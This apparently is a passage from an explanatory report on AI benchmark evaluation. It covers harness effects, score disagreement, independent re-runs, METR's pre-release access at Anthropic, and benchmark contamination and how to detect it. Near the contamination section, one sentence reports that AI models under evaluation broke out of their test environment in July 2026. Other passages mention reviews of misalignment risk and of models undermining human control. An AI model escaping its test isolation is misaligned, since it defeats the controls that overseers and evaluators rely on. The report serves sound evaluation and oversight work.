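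ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more detail about an earlier model. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on its reasoning effort. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six effort levels. Surprisingly, the model did better on the standard harness with reasoning turned off (35.2%) than at low effort (17.5%), possibly because it then puts more of its thinking into the visible notes, which that harness keeps. Adding a fixed number of points can't correct for the harness, because its effect depends on reasoning effort.

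The 62.7% and 99.9% scores are also each the best of six results at different effort levels, and ARC Prize runs each configuration only once. Picking the best result hardly matters for a gap of 37 points, but it could easily decide the ranking of two models a point apart.

ARC Prize released both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on launch day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The opening summary of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score, which was obtained with an adapter. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in July came from the standard harness, so the two scores are not directly comparable. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is a very large improvement but about 37 points smaller than the rise from 7.8% to 99.9%.

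### Should every model get the same harness?

A common harness lets everyone work under the same conditions. ARC Prize describes its shared interface as a consistent comparison across providers, and it believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games through that interface. A tailored harness can also contain part of the solution. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The first score presumably depended heavily on the work of the people who built the harness. Epoch AI adds that a developer who customises the harness for each model can end up tuning it to the benchmark.

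OpenAI made the opposite case in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out much of the game again at each turn. OpenAI then turned on retained reasoning and compaction, the settings it uses in its own products. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

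According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. The Decoder also describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older style of interface that lacked some newer features. If developers train their models to rely on different kinds of memory, using the same harness for everyone can still be unfair, because the missing features hold some models back more than others.

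OpenAI's argument seems right for anyone who wants to know what the model can do in practice. Customers use the model with its memory features on, so a low score that results from discarding its reasoning is a poor predictor of the performance they will get. The Duke result is weak evidence against adapters of this kind, because retained reasoning and compaction are general features that contain no strategy for any particular game. But an adapter score measures a model together with its developer's memory system, so it can't show that the model alone is better than a rival's.

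ARC Prize now reports both results. That seems the best answer when a tester has the resources, and an outside tester could do the same for scores that developers now measure themselves. For coding, Epoch AI similarly says that a simple shared harness is usually enough to compare models, but that measuring the most a model can do requires a leading product such as Claude Code. Both approaches take extra engineering work and involve trade-offs in how easily others can reproduce the result.

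### How often do reported scores disagree?

These examples come from a few well-known benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers many more, with about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, spanning 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Its system joins descriptions of benchmarks, records of evaluation runs and information about models. It first matches names, because one model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". It then files each score under a particular benchmark, subset and scoring rule, so that it does not compare a score on algebra problems with one on a whole mathematics test.

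The run records come from Every Eval Ever, a shared reporting format and public database described in IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. Contributors had to convert results from 31 formats. Each record lists who produced a score, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and how to interpret the score. When two records conflict, the database keeps both.

Reuel and colleagues found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there is no second score to check it against. That party may be an independent leaderboard rather than the developer.

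They also found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the run, such as the sampling temperature or the prompt template. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the outside evaluators' records had 16.6% of these fields filled in and the developers' had none. The figure for developers may understate how much they disclose, because the person who copied a score into the database may have overlooked a footnote. Anthropic, for instance, published the number of trials and whether reasoning was on for several of its SWE-bench scores. Still, people who compare scores in bulk work from records like these, so they don't have the missing settings.

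The direct evidence of disagreement comes from the few results that several organisations reported. In 94 of 181 of these groups of scores (51.9%), the difference exceeded the study's 5% threshold. IBM Research reports that scores on nominally identical evaluations can differ by up to 20 points. Hugging Face researchers traced conflicting MMLU scores for the same Llama model to different harnesses.

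These 181 groups are a small and unusual part of the data. Organisations are more likely to repeat someone else's test of a model if the model is famous or if they doubt the first score. So the 51.9% can't be applied to results that only one party reported, but it does show that large disagreements are common among scores that can be checked.

### A benchmark where most scores match

Epoch AI found much better agreement on GPQA Diamond, the 198-question science test. It took one strong model from each of eight developers and compared the published score with the average from its own runs:

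| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

The largest gap is 2.8 points, and none of the eight gaps is statistically significant. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare, at least on this benchmark. Mistral's row is weaker evidence than the others because the company had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral endorsed.

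Epoch AI also found a clear exception. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI got an average of 55%, plus or minus three points, over 16 runs. It attributed the gap to different evaluation settings, but could not identify which ones because evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature they used. The model is missing from the table above because Epoch AI chose each developer's best-performing model, which for Anthropic was Opus 4.1. A comparison of one model per developer can easily miss a case like this.

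### What can 198 questions show?

GPQA Diamond's questions are a sample of all the similar questions that its authors could have written. Another 198 would have suited some models better and others worse, and the *standard error* measures how much a score typically varies for this reason. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, a simple estimate of its standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

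A score of 80% on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or about 2.8 points. The 95% margin is roughly twice that, about 5.6 points either way. Running the same questions 16 times reduces the variation between runs, but the sample still has only 198 questions, so most of this error remains.

Comparing two models on the same questions is somewhat easier, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores. The uncertainty in the difference depends on how many questions only one of the models gets right. Suppose one model answers 160 of 198 questions correctly and another answers 154, a lead of three points. If the first model alone is right on 18 questions and the second alone on 12, the standard error of the difference is about √30 / 198, or 2.8 points, so the lead could easily be luck. If the first model alone were right on six questions and the second alone on none, the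 same lead would be much better evidence that the first model is stronger.

A table of averages doesn't show how many questions two models disagreed on. Without that information, a cautious reader has to treat the scores as if they came from separate samples. Two models near 80% would then have to differ by about eight points before the gap is clearly more than chance. The published scores for Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 span only 1.8 points, or fewer than four questions, so they don't establish which of the three is best at science questions.

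Sampling error also makes Epoch AI's comparison lenient. Its standard errors are between 2.0 and 3.2 points, so its test could only detect gaps larger than about four to six points. But Epoch AI and the developers ran the same models on the same 198 questions, so the choice of questions affected both sides equally. A test that counted only the variation between runs would detect smaller gaps.

Six of the seven truly self-reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven average 1.1 points higher. If neither side tended to score higher, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight. Self-reported scores may therefore tend to be slightly higher, perhaps because developers choose settings that suit their models, but seven scores are too few to show it. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet gap is much larger, at 10 points, which is more than three of Epoch AI's standard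 errors.

### Why both findings can be true

Scores disagree often in the Evaluation Cards data and rarely in Epoch AI's comparison, largely because the two cover different kinds of test. GPQA Diamond has few parts that an evaluator can change. The model reads a question and picks one of four answers, and Epoch AI found that prompts usually make little difference to modern reasoning models on such tests. Epoch AI adds that prompts used to matter more, which may partly explain the exception in 2024. Reuel and colleagues included hundreds of other benchmarks. Some of these let a model use tools over many steps, and on those the harness can easily shift a score by more than 5%.

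Epoch AI tested leading models on a benchmark that many people run, so a badly inflated score would probably attract attention. Less prominent models get less scrutiny, and outsiders may also have more trouble running them properly. When Epoch AI tested open-weight models through different cloud providers, some providers returned errors or cut-off replies, and service was noticeably worse for a newer model. These failures lower the score an outsider measures, even if the developer's score was accurate.

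The two studies also count disagreement differently. Epoch AI asked whether each gap was larger than its estimate of sampling error, while Reuel and colleagues applied a fixed threshold. On a small benchmark, chance alone can produce a gap above that threshold. A year's AIME papers contain 30 questions, so two runs that differ by two correct answers are 6.7 points apart. Some of the 94 disagreements may therefore be noise, though noise can't explain gaps of 20 points on a large benchmark such as MMLU.

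Scores can also match when reports omit settings. If the prompt barely affects a GPQA score, two evaluators can leave it out and still agree. The omission matters when the scores differ and someone wants to know why. In a project described by IBM Research, the Every Eval Ever team re-ran models on tasks from the HELM leaderboard and converted both sets of results to the same format. Most of the scores matched, and the team could trace the mismatches to faults in the procedure. Epoch AI had no such record for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its 10-point gap remains unexplained.

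## Who confirms a developer's score, and what does that confirm?

Nobody confirms most of the scores developers report. The Evaluation Cards data showed that very few have a second result to check them against, so readers have to rely on one party's claim.

Other scores get more scrutiny. Another company may copy the score into its own table, or a leaderboard may list it. An outsider may rerun the test on the public version of the model. The benchmark's owner may test the model on held-out items, and an outside body may examine the model before release. Each is generally better evidence than the one before, but the checks confirm different things, and the outsiders with the best access often can't publish what they saw.

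### Copied and listed scores

Copying a score adds no evidence. If five companies print Birch-2's 78% on LabChem beside their own results, Birch's measurement is still the only one. A careful company can confirm that it and Birch used the same version of LabChem, but it can't see Birch-2's replies or how Birch marked them. The score now appears in six reports, so a reader who doesn't trace it may think that six companies agree on it.

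A leaderboard listing confirms only what the leaderboard's owner has checked, and owners' checks vary widely. ARC Prize, for example, runs a Community Leaderboard for systems that it has not tested. Entrants must publish code that reproduces their results, and ARC Prize reviews each entry lightly but does not run the code. Its *ARC AGI Community Leaderboard* page calls self-reported scores "untrustworthy by design", and ARC Prize collects these scores but does not show them on its website. A listing there therefore confirms that a method exists and that others can inspect it.

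The Epoch AI benchmarking hub includes scores from Epoch AI's own runs and from outside sources. Its written policy is to list them in separate tables and to give the source of each outside score. Epoch AI includes outside benchmarks partly because running them itself would be too expensive. It takes their results from official leaderboards where it can, and relies on the benchmarks' creators to verify submissions. It warns that it knows less about how these scores were produced.

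This division of labour is reasonable, but it can require trust at several steps. Someone who takes an outside score from the hub trusts Epoch AI to have copied it correctly, Epoch AI trusts the leaderboard's owner, and the owner may have trusted the developer. Readers can trace these steps using Epoch AI's source column, but not from a chart that combines both tables and omits that column.

### Running the test again

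Epoch AI independently re-runs benchmarks on public models with Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework. It normally runs each model 16 times on GPQA Diamond and eight times on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems. It uses each model's default temperature and publishes code very close to what it ran. For most of these benchmarks, anyone can open a log and read each question, the model's full reply and how the software marked it. Visitors must first pass a bot check, which is meant to keep the logs out of training data. Epoch AI withholds the MATH logs because of a copyright question, and for FrontierMath it shows only the ten public questions.

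If Epoch AI ran Birch-2 on LabChem and also got 78%, that would be good evidence that Birch had reported an honest result and that its setup was not unusually favourable. Such re-runs usually agree with developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, as the previous section described. But the re-run would use the same 250 questions and the same answer key, so if Birch-2 had memorised the answers, both scores would be inflated. Epoch AI is confident that its results are accurate under its settings, but warns that contamination may inflate them.

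An outsider's harness can also introduce errors. Three older open-weight models scored between 13% and 15% in Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond runs, although random guessing on four-option questions would give about 25%. The models had often failed to put their answers in the required format, so the software gave those answers no points. These scores are independent and presumably repeatable, but they are poor estimates of the models' scientific knowledge. Epoch AI explains the problem openly, which is one advantage of publishing the logs.

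### What official guidance asks evaluators to record

Government bodies have begun to set out how outsiders should run such tests. The most detailed joint guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members include the United States and the United Kingdom. The guidance builds on NIST's draft AI 800-2 and refers evaluators to work on log analysis by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute.

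NAAIMES recommends that evaluators save every input and output, including those of any model that grades the replies, and label each run as a debugging, development or final run. They should also record whether the model's safeguards were on. If they adjust the prompt, they should note each change, the reason for it and its effect, along with the settings they tried and rejected. Otherwise an evaluator could try 20 prompts and publish the best result without disclosing the other 19.

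The guidance also advises against tuning a prompt on the questions that produce the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result. NAAIMES calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and on a small benchmark they would make the final score less precise. LabChem has 250 questions, so only 50 to 75 would be left for the final score, and a result of 81% would have a margin of error of roughly nine to eleven points either way. For a benchmark that small, it may be better to fix one sensible prompt in advance and score all the questions.

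In this guidance, NAAIMES tells evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy. The comparison is meant to catch a model that a cloud provider is serving badly, for example with a wrongly configured prompt format. Evaluators use the developer's scores only to detect faults in their own runs, and they still have to measure the model's score themselves.

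That is sensible, but it could make evaluators less independent than they look. Suppose an evaluator gets 70% where the developer reported 80%, looks for bugs, fixes two and gets 79%. If the first run had given 79%, the evaluator might never have looked for bugs, and any that raised the score would have stayed. Repeated across many evaluations, this habit would bring outside results closer to the developers' figures. The early check is also very weak if it uses only five questions, since a model that truly scores 80% will get three or fewer of them right about a quarter of the time. Checking the logs just as carefully when the scores agree would reduce the bias.

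### Testing on questions the developer has not seen

Unlike other outsiders, a benchmark's owner can test models on unpublished items. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC Prize Verified*, a score counts as verified only if it was obtained on the hidden test set through ARC Prize's own process.

ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* compares early scores on public items with scores on a hidden set. A program that had won an earlier competition scored 39% on the public items but 17% on the hidden ones, and Claude 3.5 fell from 21% to 14%. A system by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt scored about the same on both, at 42% and 43%. The public items in that version of the benchmark were also easier, so memorisation or tuning may explain only part of the drops. Still, Greenblatt's system scored only three points higher than the competition winner on the public items,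 but more than twice as high on the hidden ones.

ARC Prize calls its main hidden set "semi-private" because it must send the questions to the developers' servers to test their models. It requires every provider to agree to keep none of the data, and by default it gives models no web search. It still expects that some questions may leak over time, a risk *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) also acknowledges. ARC Prize therefore releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year and watches the gap between public and hidden scores, since a shrinking gap can mean that the hidden questions have leaked.

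ARC Prize accepts donations and free computing from AI companies, but it discloses them and does not let donors delay results or see the hidden questions. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it. Three academics review ARC Prize's policy but not each result. ARC Prize publishes a result within 30 days of the model's release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already public. It can remove results and ban a party that manipulates them.

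It also limits what it will test. No run may cost more than $10,000, and a commercial provider must earn over $10 million a month. The revenue rule is meant to favour companies whose customers push them to build generally useful models rather than models tuned to a test. That effect is plausible but not guaranteed, since the models that recalled SWE-bench fixes came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

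ARC Prize sometimes verifies open-source systems from outside these companies, and it requires their public and hidden scores to be close, within three percentage points for ARC-AGI-2. The hidden set has 120 tasks, each worth 0.8 points, so chance alone could easily produce a larger gap, and an honest entrant might fail the check.

A verified score is strong evidence that ARC Prize obtained that result on questions the developer had not published and probably had not trained on. ARC Prize can't inspect a provider's servers, so it has to trust that the provider will delete the data as promised and that customers will get the model it tested. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks with modest computation and 88% with far more. A version that OpenAI later released, o3-medium, scored 53%. The preview cost an estimated $200 per task at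 the lower setting and $20,000 at the higher one, so the drop may come from less computation, a different model or both. The higher setting could not finish a single task under the present cap.

Competitors can also check each other's results. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the MLPerf benchmarks, which measure how fast hardware trains and runs AI models. Companies submit code along with their results, and other submitters can review the entries before MLCommons publishes them. A rival chipmaker has the expertise to spot a forbidden shortcut and a strong motive to report it. Language-model developers could review each other's results on public benchmarks in the same way if they shared their harnesses and logs, though they might not want rivals to see a model's private reasoning. But rivals have little reason to object to an error that raises everyone's score.

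### Access before release

Outsiders who start testing a model after its release can't affect the decision to release it, and they can't test models that a company uses only internally. A few organisations therefore get earlier access. The best known is METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release. METR has also worked with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access to models and free usage.

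In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are to see this information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no equity in the company being evaluated.

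"Reviewed by METR" can mean very different things. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 report on misalignment risk with only the company's internal report to work from. They disclose that Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it, and that it did neither. Reviewers working this way can check whether a report's argument follows from its evidence, but not whether the evidence is right.

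Even so, an outside reader with some non-public material can find errors that the public would miss. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. One fixed input to that argument was the result of a survey of how staff used the models. METR found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and it criticised the survey's small sample and question framing. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of later evidence, and judged the report's own evidence inadequate.

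### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's most extensive investigation of this kind also shows a limit of outside access. METR examined how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before, and how much of the change came from AI doing research work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees inside the company for more than eleven weeks. They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free usage for the work.

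Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information and redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that rivals could use to speed up their own work. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

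The published evidence alone leaves a wide range of answers. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gives a rate of 1.9 times the earlier one, and other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR based its judgement of about two partly on evidence that readers can't examine. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

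Even with the hidden evidence, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, a range about as wide as the one from the public analysis. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a bigger problem for readers. One competent outsider could check a simple count for everyone, but when experts can reasonably read the same evidence in different ways, it helps to have more than one group look at it.

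Even METR took some of the numbers as given. It received benchmark scores for unreleased models but, as Brinsa notes, neither asked for nor got access to the models themselves, so it analysed scores that Anthropic had measured. METR's investigation was far deeper than an independent re-run in most respects, but it did not measure the scores itself, as Epoch AI does for any public model.

The access did give the public information it would otherwise have lacked. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its separate *Review of the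 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible, since details of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggested that Congress ask for the full version. That seems a good idea, because it would let a second reader see the redacted material without revealing it to competitors.

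Critics also doubt that METR is independent enough for readers to rely on its judgement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. The social ties are a fair concern, but METR has repeatedly published disagreements with Anthropic, which is some evidence that it does not simply defer. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR itself wrote of a 2025 review of Anthropic that its practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game the process.

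Cotra (2026) raises a different problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might undermine human control. Auditors therefore have no standard to check a claim against, and other researchers can't develop one from evidence they aren't allowed to see. This objection is weaker for ordinary benchmark scores, where an evaluator at least has questions, an answer key and a scoring rule.

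### A proposal for standard outside tests

A more ambitious proposal would have outside organisations run all the benchmarks that developers report at release. The developer would choose the benchmarks and give the tester access to a near-final model at least a week before launch. The tester would use a standard setup and commit to publishing the results on launch day. Different organisations could specialise in fields such as coding or biosecurity. Ideally, they would be non-profits funded by developers, governments and other donors, with no developer on their boards.

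Supporters of the proposal point to car safety. Euro NCAP has published standard crash-test ratings since 1997. Participation is voluntary, but manufacturers take part because good ratings sell cars. They first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Euro NCAP has revised its tests several times and warns buyers not to compare ratings from different periods, a warning that most AI release tables lack.

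The comparison with car crash tests fails when the product can change after the test. A car at a dealer is nearly the same as the one that was crash-tested, and anyone can buy another to check. A developer runs its model on its own computers and can alter it without telling anyone. The outside tester would need to confirm that the released model is the one it tested, such as by repeating a sample of the questions after launch. The score of the released o3-medium shows how much the tested and released versions can differ.

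Accounting is the other comparison. After the Great Depression exposed how misleading companies' own accounts could be, the United States established common accounting rules. In 2002, after another series of scandals, it added a public board to oversee auditors. This history supports outside checks, but it also shows that they can fail, since companies had already been paying outside auditors for decades when the later scandals occurred.

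An organisation that tests AI and depends on one developer's money has a reason not to embarrass that developer. Spreading the funding across many sources only partly solves this if most of them are AI companies. Epoch AI relies mainly on philanthropic grants, though it also does some commissioned benchmarking work. Rules like ARC Prize's on donors and publication dates help because outsiders can see when an organisation breaks them.

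Cost is a weaker objection for large developers than for small ones. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's $40,000 bill is trivial compared with the cost of building a leading model, but a university group might struggle to pay its share. Access may be a harder problem, because developers would have to hand over unreleased models in the week before a launch, when they are busiest. A week also leaves little time to investigate a surprising result or run slow agent tests several times. If developers choose the benchmarks, they can leave out the ones on which their models do badly, which a short compulsory list would prevent.

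Developers can fairly object that a standard harness understates the performance of models built to work with particular tools. Under the proposal, the outsider would therefore run both the standard setup and the developer's own, and publish both scores. This costs more, but it is feasible, since ARC Prize already does it for ARC-AGI-3.

None of this would correct a wrong answer key. An outside tester would still mark 4.7 wrong on LabChem's item 112, so it would also need the time and money to audit the questions.

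Developers also have little incentive to give up control over their headline numbers. Supporters of outside testing hope that one company will volunteer and make the others look evasive. Large customers could apply more pressure by requiring outside results before they sign a contract. In the meantime, developers could agree on shared methods for public benchmarks, re-run their current and older models, and publish the results in a joint report. They would still do the measuring themselves, but the scores would be much easier to compare.

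## How does contamination raise a score, and which tests detect it?

Suppose that a model can solve a share *p* of a benchmark's questions unaided and that a share *α* of the questions have leaked. If the leaked questions are as hard as the rest and the model answers all of them correctly, its expected score is

*p* + *α*(1 − *p*)

If Alder-3 could really solve 75% of LabChem and a fifth of the questions had leaked, it would score 80%. A model that could solve 95% would gain only one point from the same leak. Contamination can therefore change the order of models as well as raise their scores.

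Real models recall only part of their training data, and some recall more than others. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a machine-translation study in which contamination raised the scores of an eight-billion-parameter model about 2.5 times as much as it raised those of a one-billion-parameter model.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides direct evidence of leaks in recent models. It covers 20 benchmarks and reports that some base models, which have not yet had their final rounds of training, can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for those questions lowers some models' scores substantially and changes their ranking. This correction underestimates ability, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. In the LabChem example, it would cut Alder-3's score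 from 80% to 60%, when the true figure is 75%.

### Five kinds of contamination

Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by which remedies fail against it. They first ask whether the information reaches the model during training or during the test. If it arrives during training, they then ask what the information is about.

| Kind | What the model has met | Remedy it survives | What can close it |
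|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question itself, in any wording | – | Holding the questions out, or removing them from the training data |
| Derivative | The document behind the question | Holding the questions out | Tracking which sources are public; questions that combine several sources |
| Temporal | The later event that settled the answer | Tracking the sources | Questions still unresolved when training ended |
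| Distributional | Many questions with the same pattern | Writing new questions after training ended | Altered or freshly generated versions |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Every control on training data | Isolation, a clean test environment and review of transcripts |

Direct contamination is the familiar kind. For example, a student posts a LabChem question and its solution on a forum, and a web crawler collects the page for Alder's training data. Paraphrases and translations also count, and can help a model just as much. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level.

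Researchers can also leak a benchmark by using it. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) examined 255 papers that had tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Based on OpenAI's data policy, it estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to these models in the first year. This does not show that OpenAI trained on those samples.

Angulo and colleagues illustrate derivative contamination with a private clinical genomics benchmark whose questions come from published case reports. The questions are kept private, but the reports are on the web, so the model can recall a link between a gene and a disease instead of inferring it from the evidence in the question.

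Temporal contamination affects questions that ask for a prediction. Suppose a benchmark gives a model the evidence available in 2020 and asks which gene causes a disease. Researchers identified the gene in 2023, so a model trained on text from 2024 can answer from its training data instead of the evidence. Checking the supplied sources won't detect this, because they all predate the discovery.

A newly written question can still follow an old pattern. Models that score high on new word problems often fail when someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. Angulo and colleagues call this distributional contamination. It is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning, since students also learn by practising many similar problems.

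Whether any of this counts as contamination depends on what Alder claims about its model. Training on the textbooks behind LabChem is legitimate if Alder claims that the model has extensive knowledge of chemistry, but it undermines the score if Alder claims that the model can reason from experimental evidence to a new conclusion.

A held-out set prevents only direct contamination, because its owner controls only who sees the questions. The owner can't take the case reports off the web, erase a discovery from the model's knowledge, remove every similar problem from the training data, or stop the model from looking up the underlying facts during the test. The protection against direct contamination lasts only as long as the questions stay private.

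Acquired contamination happens during a particular run, so it can affect one run and not another, even with the same model and questions. Suppose Alder gives its model only a calculator, while an outside tester gives it a calculator and web access. Only the outside tester's run lets the model find LabChem's answers online. The university group can't certify in advance that every future run will be clean, so each score needs its own evidence that the run was clean. Isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026 when AI models under evaluation broke out of their test environment.

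### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the benchmark. Developers usually compare *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or word fragments. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes a current version that splits each benchmark item into a question, an answer and sometimes a passage. The scan finds any run of eight word fragments that a question shares with a training document, extends the match as far as possible, and scores the overlap. The team removed documents that scored 0.85 or higher and found that contamination was rare throughout its data.

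The scan gives useful evidence about copied text, but according to the report, it can't find paraphrased or translated items. The team removed contamination only for the 18 benchmarks it reports results on, so anyone testing the model on a different benchmark would have to scan the data again.

Shorter matches catch more altered text but also produce more false alarms. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that the overlap check for GPT-3 in 2020 flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks. Such a match can occur when the benchmark and the training data both include a passage from the same public page, even if the training data contains neither the question nor the answer.

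Developers can search by meaning too. *IronLLM* (2026) describes a check that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then looks for texts whose numbers are close to those of a benchmark question. A match counts as contamination only if it is also a request for the same thing as the benchmark question. The developers run this check only on the instructions used for fine-tuning. They check the much larger pre-training data for five-gram overlap instead, so a reworded question there could still go undetected.

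Both searches require the training data, which most developers keep private. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes three levels of access for people without that data: the model's weights, only the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and only its replies. Most users of closed models have only the replies.

### Marker strings and recitation

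A benchmark's makers can make contamination easier to detect by putting a *canary string*, a long random sequence of characters, in every file. A developer can search the training data for the string and discard the files that contain it. An outsider can give a model the first half of the string and see whether it produces the second half, which would be almost impossible to guess.

However, someone who copies a question may leave out the string. The student who posts one LabChem problem to a forum, for example, has no reason to include it. The string can also appear on a page that discusses the benchmark without giving any answers, so a model that can complete the string wasn't necessarily trained on the questions. Including the string takes little effort and is worthwhile, but a model's failure to complete it is poor evidence that the benchmark stayed out of training.

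Outsiders can also ask a model for the test material itself, as OpenAI did when it probed three companies' models for SWE-bench fixes. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites a variation for multiple-choice tests in which researchers hid one wrong option and asked the model to fill it in. Some commercial models could, which is strong evidence of exposure because knowing the subject doesn't reveal which wrong answers an examiner chose.

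A model's failure to recite benchmark text is much weaker evidence about contamination than a successful recitation. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) notes that closed models have safeguards against reproducing training text word for word, and these can hide memorisation.

### The published order against shuffled orders

If the order of a benchmark's questions is arbitrary, a model should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than others unless it has seen the file. After seeing the file several times, it may assign question 2 a higher probability when it follows question 1. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) turns this into a statistical test.

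The tester joins all the questions into one text in their published order and calculates the probability the model assigns to that text. The tester then shuffles the questions 99 times, repeats the calculation for each shuffled order, and ranks all 100 orders by probability. If the model was not trained on the file, the published order is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of coming first, which would give *p* = 0.01. More generally, the smallest possible *p*-value with *r* shuffles is 1/(1 + *r*).

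In trials with deliberate contamination, the test worked on models as small as 1.4 billion parameters and on test sets of only 1,000 examples. It could detect benchmarks that appeared only a few times in the training data. When Oren and colleagues applied it to four popular public models, they found little evidence of widespread contamination.

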